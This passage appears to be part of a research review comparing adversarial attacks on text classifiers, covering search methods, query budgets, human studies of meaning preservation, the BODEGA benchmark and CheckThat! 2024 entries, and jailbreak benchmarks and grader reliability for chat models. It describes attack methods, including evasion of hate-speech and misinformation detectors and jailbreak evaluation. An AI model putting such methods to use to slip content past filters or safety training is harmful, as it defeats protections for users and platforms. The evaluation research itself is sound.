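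At thresholds of 0.7, even with this advantage, continued sampling trails ranking by deletion by 15 points and beam search by 26. Choosing among substitutes now adds 43 points instead of 5. The order in which words are tried still matters little, since ranking by deletion beats a random order by only 2.1 points. DiscreteZOO does worse than random-order ranking despite making more queries, so estimating a direction was less useful than trying the words. On SNLI, where there are fewer words to change, continued sampling comes much closer to beam search (84.5% against 90.1%).

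Without constraints, the three baselines that try one replacement per word succeed 56% to 78% of the time, while all the other methods come close to 100%. Continued sampling reaches 98.7% in about 16 queries, but it changes 37.5% of the words, compared with 16.4% for ranking by deletion and 8.9% for beam search. In a 20-word sentence, that is seven or eight words for continued sampling and about two for beam search. Search still makes a large difference among these methods, but in how many words they change rather than how often they succeed.

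### Too strict or too loose?

Berger and colleagues argue that the constraints are too strict and the victim models too easy to fool. However, Morris and colleagues based the 0.9 threshold on human judgments, and people on average did not agree that TextFooler's looser rules preserved meaning. Berger and colleagues report no human ratings for their examples at 0.7. Beam search's 90.2% may therefore include many sentences whose meaning changed. If so, the wider gaps between methods partly reflect how well each method finds bad paraphrases.

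The embeddings offer very few close synonyms, but lowering the similarity threshold admits poor ones along with the good ones. A better benchmark would enlarge the search space by adding replacements that people have approved in context, instead of lowering the threshold. It could also use longer texts. Berger and colleagues tested only MR and SNLI. At the same strict thresholds, Yoo and colleagues found a gap of 17.3 points between the best and worst black-box methods on Yelp, counting the random order, compared with 4.8 on MR. A long review has enough replaceable words that choosing a combination is hard even if each word has only two or three substitutes.

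Such a benchmark should also report how many valid perturbations each input has. For inputs with a few hundred, exhaustive search would show exactly which ones an attack can break. If exhaustive search succeeded on 22% of sentences and a ranking method on 17%, the ranking method would have broken 77% of the breakable sentences, which is a better measure of the search than either success rate alone. Random search under the same rules would provide a lower reference point, and more robust victim models would keep every method from reaching 100%.

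### Newer searches that use scores

Researchers kept proposing search methods after 2020, some in direct response to the benchmark. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) adopted the benchmark's requirement of a fixed search space and tried to rank words with fewer queries.

Their attack multiplies two scores for each word. One comes from an attention model, a separate network that learns which words matter for a label and needs no queries to the victim. The other is the largest drop in the victim's confidence when the word is replaced with a substitute. To avoid testing every substitute, the attack groups those that produce similar sentence vectors and tests one from each group. It forms the groups by locality-sensitive hashing, which takes the dot product of each sentence vector with five random vectors and records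 the signs. Two sentence vectors at an angle θ get the same five signs with probability (1 − θ/π)^5, or 59% for an angle of 18°. The attack repeats the hashing 15 times and uses the round with the fewest groups.

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked the same 1,000 texts and the same victims with every method, and they adopted each rival's source of substitutes and main constraints in turn. Against BERT on IMDB, the results were:

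| Rival search | Rival's success | Rival's queries | New attack's success | New attack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 99.0% | 81,351 | 97.4% | 737 |
| Genetic | 66.3% | 7,945 | 71.1% | 379 |
| PWWS | 97.5% | 1,584 | 96.4% | 563 |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 1,130 | 98.4% | 750 |

Overall, they report 75% fewer queries, with a loss of less than two points in success. Much of that average reduction comes from the comparison with population-based methods. They claim at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler, but their own figures for BERT on the sentence pairs of MNLI show a reduction of only 12% (from 113 queries to 100). The query counts also leave out the labelled data used to train the attention model, a resource the competing methods don't have.

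The gain is clearest under a fixed query budget. With WordNet synonyms and 1,000 queries per text, the attack by Maheshwary and colleagues succeeded on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best rival. When they replaced its ranking with a random order and set no query limit, its success rate against BERT on IMDB fell only from 96.4% to 90.5%, but the share of changed words rose from 7.5% to 13.3%. The random order also took slightly fewer queries (508 versus 563), so the ranking mainly helped here by reducing the number of edits.

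Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the victim's scores and uses it to choose the next text to try. The model assumes that similar texts get similar scores, and it measures the similarity of texts s and s′ as

K(s, s′) = σ² × Π exp(−[w_i ≠ w′_i] / β_i)

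where σ² is a constant and the bracket is 1 if the words at position i differ and 0 if they match. Each difference multiplies the similarity by exp(−1/β_i), which is 0.14 for β_i = 0.5 and 0.90 for β_i = 10. A small β_i therefore marks an important word, and the attack re-estimates these values as scores come in, instead of fixing a ranking at the start. To keep the calculations manageable, it works on blocks of up to 40 words. Once it fools the victim, it makes further queries to reduce the number of changed words.

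Lee and colleagues also matched each rival's substitutes and query budget. Against BERT, they found:

| Rival search and dataset | Rival's success | Rival's queries | New attack's success | New attack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, AG News | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| PWWS, MR | 82.0% | 143 | 88.3% | 94 |
| TextFooler, AG News | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| TextFooler, MR | 89.2% | 115 | 95.7% | 67 |
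| Particle swarm, AG News | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |
| Particle swarm, MR | 90.9% | 6,299 | 90.9% | 403 |

The 20-point gain over PWWS is far larger than any gain from a better search in the benchmark's embedding space on MR. But the new attack tied exactly with particle swarm on MR against BERT, an LSTM and another transformer, XLNet. Both searches probably found an adversarial example for every sentence that had one, so only efficiency could still improve.

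Lee and colleagues say that greedy attacks have a much smaller search space than theirs. By their count, 20 words with 10 substitutes each would give 201 texts for a greedy attack and 11^20 for their own. But 201 is the number of texts that a ranked search visits, not the number that the rules allow. The new attack can return to a word, but it always picks from the original word's list, so it can't drift as continued sampling can. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from search. This is uncertain because their definition of the space, a product of word lists, doesn't include rules about the whole text, such as TextFooler's sentence-similarity check.

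### Attacks that see only the label

Much of the later work concerns decision-only attacks, which usually run in two stages. The attacker replaces words at random until the label changes, then uses the remaining queries to move the text back toward the original. Success depends largely on the random start, and the search mainly improves the result.

*TextHacker* tested an attack that uses four synonyms per word, up to 2,000 queries and a limit of 25% on changed words. The attack estimates which words matter from which replacements switch the label back. It succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against BERT, compared with 78.8% for the best decision-only rival. Replacing its local search with random synonym swaps still gave 80.2%, and replacing it with random restoring of original words gave 81.0%, both above the rival. The local search did reduce the share of changed words, which was 3.4% instead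 of 5.3%, or about 7 words instead of 11 in an average review.

Recent papers allow far fewer queries. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) set a limit of ten, and TextFooler and PWWS had success rates of 0.2% or less on the datasets reported. This is unsurprising, since ten queries aren't enough even to rank the words of a 20-word sentence. Q-FAKER makes no queries. It trains a substitute classifier on other data for the same task, keeps the first half of the original text and has a language model write a new ending that misleads the substitute. Its success rate ranged from 0.7% on a spam dataset to 54.6% on one of sensitive information. All the attacks had the same victims and query limit, but an attack that may rewrite half the text has a very different search space from one that swaps synonyms, so we can't tell from these results which searches better.

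Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed 100 queries in *PivotAttack*. Their attack looks for a small set of words that, when kept, usually preserve the predicted label even if other words change. It tests candidate sets by randomly masking the remaining words, giving more queries to the sets whose effect is least certain, and then replaces the words in the chosen set. It beat seven decision-only rivals in most tests, usually by a few points. On MR, it succeeded 47.5% of the time against BERT, compared with 41.3% for the best rival, and 32.1% of the time against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model, compared with 30.0%.

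Choosing the set of words at random lowered PivotAttack's success rate against an LSTM from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, so this part of the search contributes three to five percentage points. PivotAttack's limit on changed words normally depends on how many queries remain. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10%, its success rates fell to 47.2% and 14.4%, slightly below the best rivals' 48.3% and 14.5%. If those rivals worked under a similar fixed limit, the looser rule could account for PivotAttack's whole lead in these two tests.

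*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) controlled more of the conditions. All five decision-only attacks found their random start the same way, so they have the same success rate (93.6% against BERT on MR with 100 queries) and differ only in the quality of the text. The table gives the percentage of words each attack changed on MR.

| Query budget | HLA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
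|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 25.2 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| 150 | 24.1 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 12.1 |

LBA proposes random replacements for words already changed in its starting text and queries the victim model only about the promising ones. It judges them by text quality and by how often changes at that position have fooled the model before. Its lead over the next-best attack shrinks from 7.5 points with 50 queries to 2.4 with 150, so the choice of search matters most when queries are scarce. Part of the lead may come from LBA's goal rather than its search, because it selects texts using sentence similarity, changed words, grammar errors and perplexity, the same four measures the comparison uses for quality.

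Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each attack, made with 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB. On IMDB, the volunteers gave LBA's texts the original label 90.6% of the time. On MR, they did so 70.4% of the time for LBA and between 62.8% and 67.5% for the other attacks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These attacks nearly always fooled BERT on MR, but in roughly a third of the judgments the volunteers didn't give the original label either.

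## Do the automatic constraints preserve meaning for human readers?

Automatic constraints often fail to preserve meaning. In a 2023 study with 378 participants, readers gave 28% of successful adversarial examples a different label from the original's. A 2021 study based on human judgments of individual word swaps estimated that at least 96% of successful attacks changed the meaning. Using the same constraints for every search method still makes the comparison fair, but a success rate measures a weakness in the victim model only if the constraints reject texts whose correct label has changed.

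### How each check fails

Word-vector similarity does not depend on context, because the counter-fitted embeddings have a single vector for each word, whatever it means in a given sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Replacing "recommend" with "commend" would keep the meaning, but replacing it with "urge", a synonym of "recommend" in another sense, would not.

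Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from other words. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect test scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. It scored 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", so these forms tend to have a higher similarity than true synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore favours these forms, which are often ungrammatical as replacements.

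Attacks that use synonym dictionaries can also choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news articles. They found that 20% were WordNet synonyms for the right sense and 75% were synonyms for a different one. They used software to identify the senses, and its mistakes may have put some good replacements in the wrong group.

The other sources of replacements look worse by this standard. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings included an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense. BERT's top 30 suggestions included an average of 0.08 with the original word hidden and 0.14 with it in place. These counts probably understate the number of usable words, since WordNet omits some acceptable replacements and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate the words that weren't counted.

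Sentence-encoder similarity scores depend more on how many words two texts share than on which words differ. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, A2T replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday". The news texts that A2T altered in their experiments averaged about 0.9 in similarity to the originals. Changing the day in a news item changes a fact but probably not the topic, so a topic classifier that changed its prediction would still be wrong.

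Chiang and Lee tested the Universal Sentence Encoder by replacing up to ten words per article. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, so a threshold that admits one will usually admit the other. Even when the replacements were random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already exploited this weakness by attacking the encoder directly with antonym swaps that kept the similarity as high as possible.

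TextFooler's check is weaker still, because it compares each text with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on AG News in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. TextFooler fooled BERT 85.0% of the time with its usual check and 88.8% with no sentence check. When they kept the threshold but compared each text with the original, the success rate fell to 25.0%.

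A part-of-speech check tests only a word's grammatical role. "Urge" and "recommend" are both verbs, so swapping one for the other passes the check even though it is a bad replacement. A language-model check tests whether a word is likely in its context, but a word and its opposite are often both likely. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit in "Today was a ___ day", a sentence Hauser and colleagues used in their instructions to human raters.

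*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that takes its replacements from a language model. Human judges found that 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsensical. The paper attributes the changed meanings to replacements that fit the context but differ in meaning, including antonyms. It suggests that the nonsense came largely from a rule that let the attack delete words.

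Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 correct sentences and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to a wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. They also noticed that many of the replacements made by TFAdjusted, the strict attack that Morris and colleagues built, were just ungrammatical verb forms. The attack's high similarity thresholds favour such changes, and LanguageTool, which it uses to check grammar, misses many of them.

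### How many swaps keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving both meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues tested this kind of claim by running four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and short Yelp reviews, then asking Mechanical Turk workers to rate individual word swaps. They showed 100 swaps per attack, each in a short stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. Five workers per swap rated the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 to 7.

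They also ran a survey on word pairs without context. In its first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, so the researchers added an explanation and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test questions.

If a swap needs an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") to count as valid, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE had the lowest share even though it used a part-of-speech check and the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four.

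Most attacks change several words, and one bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and v is the share of valid swaps. With v = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, but with three words the chance is only 1.4%. Few attacks stop that early. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 11% of its successful examples on AG News and 26% on Yelp changed just one or two words. They estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

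The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, the true share of valid attacks is higher than the formula's estimate. But Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes than one. Ratings of complete texts would settle this, but they collected ratings only for single swaps.

The similarity measures still have some use, since workers were more likely to approve swaps with higher word or sentence similarity. The workers also accepted some swaps that the strict thresholds from 2020 would reject.

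### Labels, meaning and suspicion

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants about complete texts. They ran nine TextAttack recipes against DistilBERT sentiment classifiers and showed participants the successful examples, none longer than 50 words. Without seeing the originals, participants labelled each text positive or negative and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

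Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 points of the 28.1% error rate on altered texts, and the rest reflects ordinary disagreement about reviews. Participants suspected tampering in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. When they later saw the two versions together, they rated how well the meaning survived at 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4.

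Both studies covered the same four attacks:

| Attack | Valid swaps, Hauser and colleagues | Texts with the correct label, Dyrmishi and colleagues | Texts under suspicion, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

The first two columns rank the attacks in the same order, but their values are far apart. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as unaltered ones, although three-quarters of its swaps failed the test of meaning. This is possible because a garbled review can still be plainly negative. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reprints an unnatural but still clearly negative TextFooler example, in which a film's "predictable plot" became "predictable conspiring" and its "supporting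 characters" became "favours qualities".

BAE's texts aroused the least suspicion of the four attacks, but readers' labels for them were not much better than chance. In many of its successes, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

Dyrmishi and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of texts at each level of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so their sample probably contains a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks normally produce. In their data, heavier alteration made readers more suspicious but had no effect on how accurately they labelled the texts. The 60% figure for suspicion is therefore more likely to be inflated than the 28% figure for labelling.

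One of their conclusions, that grammatical errors don't make readers suspicious, may rest on a misreading of the answers. They report that participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts with errors and 73.0% of those without. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two figures are swapped, and participants were more suspicious of texts with errors. This would also explain why CLARE's texts appeared to have the most errors when readers saw them alone, but CLARE appeared to add the fewest when readers saw the originals too.

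The separate question of whether an attack had added errors doesn't have this problem. Readers said yes for 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

Tonni and colleagues measured suspicion on a scale instead of asking for a yes or no. Workers rated film-review sentences from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Sentences from four attacks averaged 2.42 and unaltered ones 2.05. Workers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the unaltered ones, a much smaller gap than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. The two studies also rank the attacks differently. Tonni and colleagues found BAE's sentences the most suspicious, ahead of TextFooler's, and don't know why.

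Correlations between the ratings and 11 automatic measures of similarity, including BERTScore, ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so a high similarity score is almost no guide to whether a sentence will look suspicious.

Longer texts may hide changes better. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review research papers. Readers who knew about the attack and looked carefully located DeepWordBug's misspellings with 96% accuracy but had more trouble finding TextFooler's synonyms.

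### Does an attacker have to go unnoticed?

Suspicion matters only if the attacker needs to deceive a reader. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five sets of rules for attacks on any kind of machine-learning system:

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter a given item so that nobody can tell | No compelling example |
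| Alter a given item but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Submit anything that looks genuine | Getting past face recognition while guards watch |
| Submit anything that carries certain content | Sending spam |
| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and couldn't find a convincing one. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the pirate has cropped the picture, and a spammer doesn't need an original message to alter.

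In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar argument about text. Someone who posts hate speech wants to get past the filter and still offend people, and has no reason to hide the edits. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the malicious meaning and making few queries. They treat small changes and fluent writing as secondary.

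They also built ROCKET, an attack that imitates ordinary users by inserting spaces and stray characters, misspelling words and adding irrelevant ones such as "peace". They tested it and older attacks against BERT, allowing each to see only the predicted label. The table gives success rates and queries on a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, and human ratings (out of 2) of how well the attacks preserved the meaning of toxic texts. "Power" is a strength setting.

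| Attack | Success | Queries | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| Particle swarm | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, power 5 | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, power 25 | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

An attacker who doesn't need stealth can use crude misspellings but still has to preserve the message, and the word-swap attacks did this badly. In one tweet, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", apparently because "toaster" can also mean a person who proposes toasts. Chen and colleagues were also surprised that ROCKET's mangled texts scored as more fluent than the other attacks' texts when measured by a language model's perplexity. They suspect that the model was trained on a lot of informal writing.

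Other attackers do need their text to look genuine. Tonni and colleagues give the examples of fake reviews, which fail if readers dismiss them as computer-altered, and phishing emails, which have to get past both a spam filter and a wary recipient. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better if they read naturally, so the disagreement is mostly about which attackers to study.

A researcher who only wants to test a classifier's robustness doesn't need to fool human readers, so the altered texts may look strange as long as the correct label stays the same. For this purpose, the labelling question Dyrmishi and colleagues asked is more useful than their question about tampering. Overly strict rules on meaning would exclude valid tests.

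### Can language models write the changes, or judge them?

Some newer attacks use a language model to write the substitutions. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes one that instructs a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, tests the result on the victim model and repeats this up to 20 times. The language model may not follow the instruction, so its output still needs checking.

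People don't always agree on that check themselves. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a language model rewrote claims to get them past misinformation detectors. The human annotators agreed perfectly on coherence, but kappa was only 0.61 for whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.61 would mean they agreed about 80% of the time.

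A language model can agree with people on whether two texts are equivalent about as well as people agree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with two people on 150 examples. Kappa for equivalence was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people.

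Another option is to test entailment in both directions, accepting a rewrite only if each text implies the other. In principle, this would catch the change from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", since neither statement implies the other. *D-Judge* (2026) uses such a test on rewritten chatbot answers. On 100 examples, the test matched people's judgments better than embedding similarity did, and people agreed with 90% of its decisions to accept a rewrite. But they were judging whether both versions gave the same amount of actionable information, and a rewrite could do that while changing other details.

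Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether texts from five decision-only attacks kept their original label. On MR, GPT-4o judged that 61% to 66% did, depending on the attack, which is close to the 63% to 70% from their human volunteers. These similar rates don't prove that GPT-4o and the volunteers accepted the same texts. GPT-4o also judged no more than 38% of any attack's MR texts to be fluent.

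Suspicion seems harder for a model to judge. Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sentences on their five-point scale and concluded that it was better at detecting altered text than at predicting how suspicious people would find it. Its ratings were still useful as one of many inputs to a statistical model, whose predictions correlated at 0.52 with the human scores.

A judge can also be too lenient with texts that have barely changed. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning, uses Llama 3.3 70B as its judge and also measures edit distance. Edit distance can be used to check whether the wording changed, but not whether the judge assessed the meaning correctly.

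The risk is greater if an attack uses the judge as a constraint, because the search may then find texts that the judge wrongly accepts. TFAdjusted's bad verb forms passed LanguageTool's checks in this way. A judge that agrees with human raters on ordinary paraphrases may therefore agree with them less on an attack's output, and researchers who rely on a model's judgment should have people rate the examples that the search returns.

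## Are text attacks compared on equal terms today?

Text attacks are only partly compared on equal terms today. Recent evaluations usually give every attack the same test inputs and measure of success, but they seldom impose the same rules or query limit. This is true both for attacks on classifiers and for the newer attacks on chat models.

### BODEGA: a score instead of a threshold

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors that builds on OpenAttack. The detectors' four tasks are to recognize articles from hyperpartisan news sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start from a rumour. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The attacked models are a BiLSTM, BERT and two sizes of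 Google's newer Gemma language model.

Most earlier comparisons set a minimum similarity and then measured success. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to choose a minimum that would suit every task, since it is unclear how many words can change before a news story loses its credibility. They made similarity part of the score instead:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

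Confusion is 1 if the victim changes its label and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model that estimates how closely two sentences match in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the texts to the length of the longer text. The final result is the average over all texts, with failed attacks counting as zero.

SCPN, OpenAttack's paraphrasing attack, shows what this does to a loose attack. On news articles it changed the label 82% of the time, second only to BERT-Attack (90%) among the eight attacks tested. But its successful examples averaged 0.09 for semantic similarity and 0.02 for character similarity, so its score is roughly

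0.82 × 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001

which the benchmark reports as 0.00. The same calculation gives BERT-Attack 0.90 × 0.63 × 0.97 ≈ 0.55. Even two unrelated articles of equal length would share more characters than 0.02 implies, so SCPN probably returned texts far shorter than the originals.

Because the score is a product, a high success rate can make up for poor similarity. An attack that fools the victim on every text with a combined similarity of 0.5 scores the same as one that fools it on half the texts with invisible changes. BODEGA also runs each attack with its default rules and sets no limit on queries, though it records them. On rumours, the genetic attack averaged 2,605 queries per text and DeepWordBug 236. Like Zeng and colleagues' test of 15 attacks, BODEGA compares finished attacks, not search methods.

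A high score doesn't guarantee a valid example. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring BERT-Attack examples against the BiLSTM for each of four tasks, and judged that 14 of the 80 had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. One example changed 1986 to 1987 in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American 1986 film. The evidence gave the year as 1986, so the classifier was right to change its answer.

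### The 2024 shared task

BODEGA then supplied the scoring for a public competition in the CheckThat! lab at the CLEF 2024 conference. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries of six teams. The organizers added a fifth task, COVID-19 misinformation, and tested three victim models: a BiLSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) that they had trained on BERT-Attack examples. The teams first saw the RoBERTa model a week before the deadline.

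For one of the 15 combinations, fact checking with the RoBERTa victim, the organizers also had human annotators compare 100 successful examples per team with the originals. The last column below gives a rough rate of valid successes, calculated by multiplying the share of labels changed by the share of meanings kept.

| Team | Main changes | Average score, all 15 | Score, fact checking | Labels changed | Meaning kept | Valid successes |
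|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.71 | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Characters and spaces | 0.49 | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.48 | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Characters and words | 0.38 | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 0.35 | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

On fact checking, the human ranking nearly reverses the automatic one. The average BLEURT similarity was 0.84 for examples from TextTrojaners, the team behind BeamAttack, and 0.89 for SINAI's. Despite this small gap, TextTrojaners' examples kept their meaning 7% of the time and SINAI's 99%. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz had the most valid successes, but 100 examples each are too few to tell which of the two did better.

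Przybyła and colleagues point out that fact checking is an unusually hard test, because changing a single name or date can alter a claim. The same attacks may do better on long news articles, where one bad replacement matters less, but the annotators didn't check the other tasks. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. They judged meaning and not whether the text looked suspicious, so SINAI's odd-looking letters might still put a reader off.

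The attacks used very different numbers of queries. TextTrojaners averaged 15,458 queries per example on rumours with the RoBERTa victim, compared with 952 for BERT-Attack. The winning team didn't report its queries. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes the team's entry, which combined several attack methods and in some cases started a second attack whenever the first failed. Extra queries may therefore account for some of the entry's large improvement over BERT-Attack, which averaged 0.43 across the 15 combinations.

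Newer attacks have also been evaluated with this scoring method. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) uses BODEGA's four original tasks and the same product of three scores.

### The same problem with chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Researchers again report success rates, but there is no label to compare with, so a grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer counts as harmful. The old sources of confusion all have counterparts here:

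| What may differ | Attacks on classifiers | Attacks on chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label, or one particular label | A lenient or a strict grader |
| Constraints | A loose or strict similarity threshold | Any text at all, or only natural-looking text |
| Search cost | Queries per text | Attempts per request, queries or computation |
| Test inputs | Texts the model already gets wrong | Requests the model would answer anyway |
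| Victim's settings | Separately trained models | Instructions from the developer, length of answers |

The first large benchmarks dealt mainly with the test inputs and the grader. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Those papers hadn't standardized the maximum length of the model's answer, which could change a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), supplied 510 harmful behaviours and a common grading procedure, and prohibited tuning on the test set. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

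*JailbreakBench* (2024) applies the same metrics to every attack but accepts attacks of any type, including those that need access to the model's parameters. An attack can therefore do well on a shared test because it has more access or fewer restrictions, much as a TextAttack recipe can do well because its constraints are loose.

Shared benchmarks have not guaranteed fair comparisons between attacks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable grading can still make such comparisons impossible.

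### Lenient graders

A model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so some of its answers are useless. Earlier graders counted too many of these answers as successes. The paper's own grader, StrongREJECT, measures how much useful information an answer gives.

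Grading errors can create a difference between two models that are equally safe. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, half of each model's answers are harmful and the grader is right 80% of the time for both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second model. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

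*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on responses from attacks on four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Using 6,642 human labels, it found that the graders were on average only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success had the lowest after correcting for false positives.

Those results need some care because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any grader gets right. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those counts give the reverse percentages. The counts fit the paper's statement that labels became rarer as harmfulness increased. If the counts are right, only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful.

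The graders look much better in a separate check. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, labelled 2,000 responses without first filtering them through a grader. HarmBench's grader, one of the four in the other study, agreed with their labels 92% of the time, wrongly flagging 4% of harmless responses and missing 18% of harmful ones.

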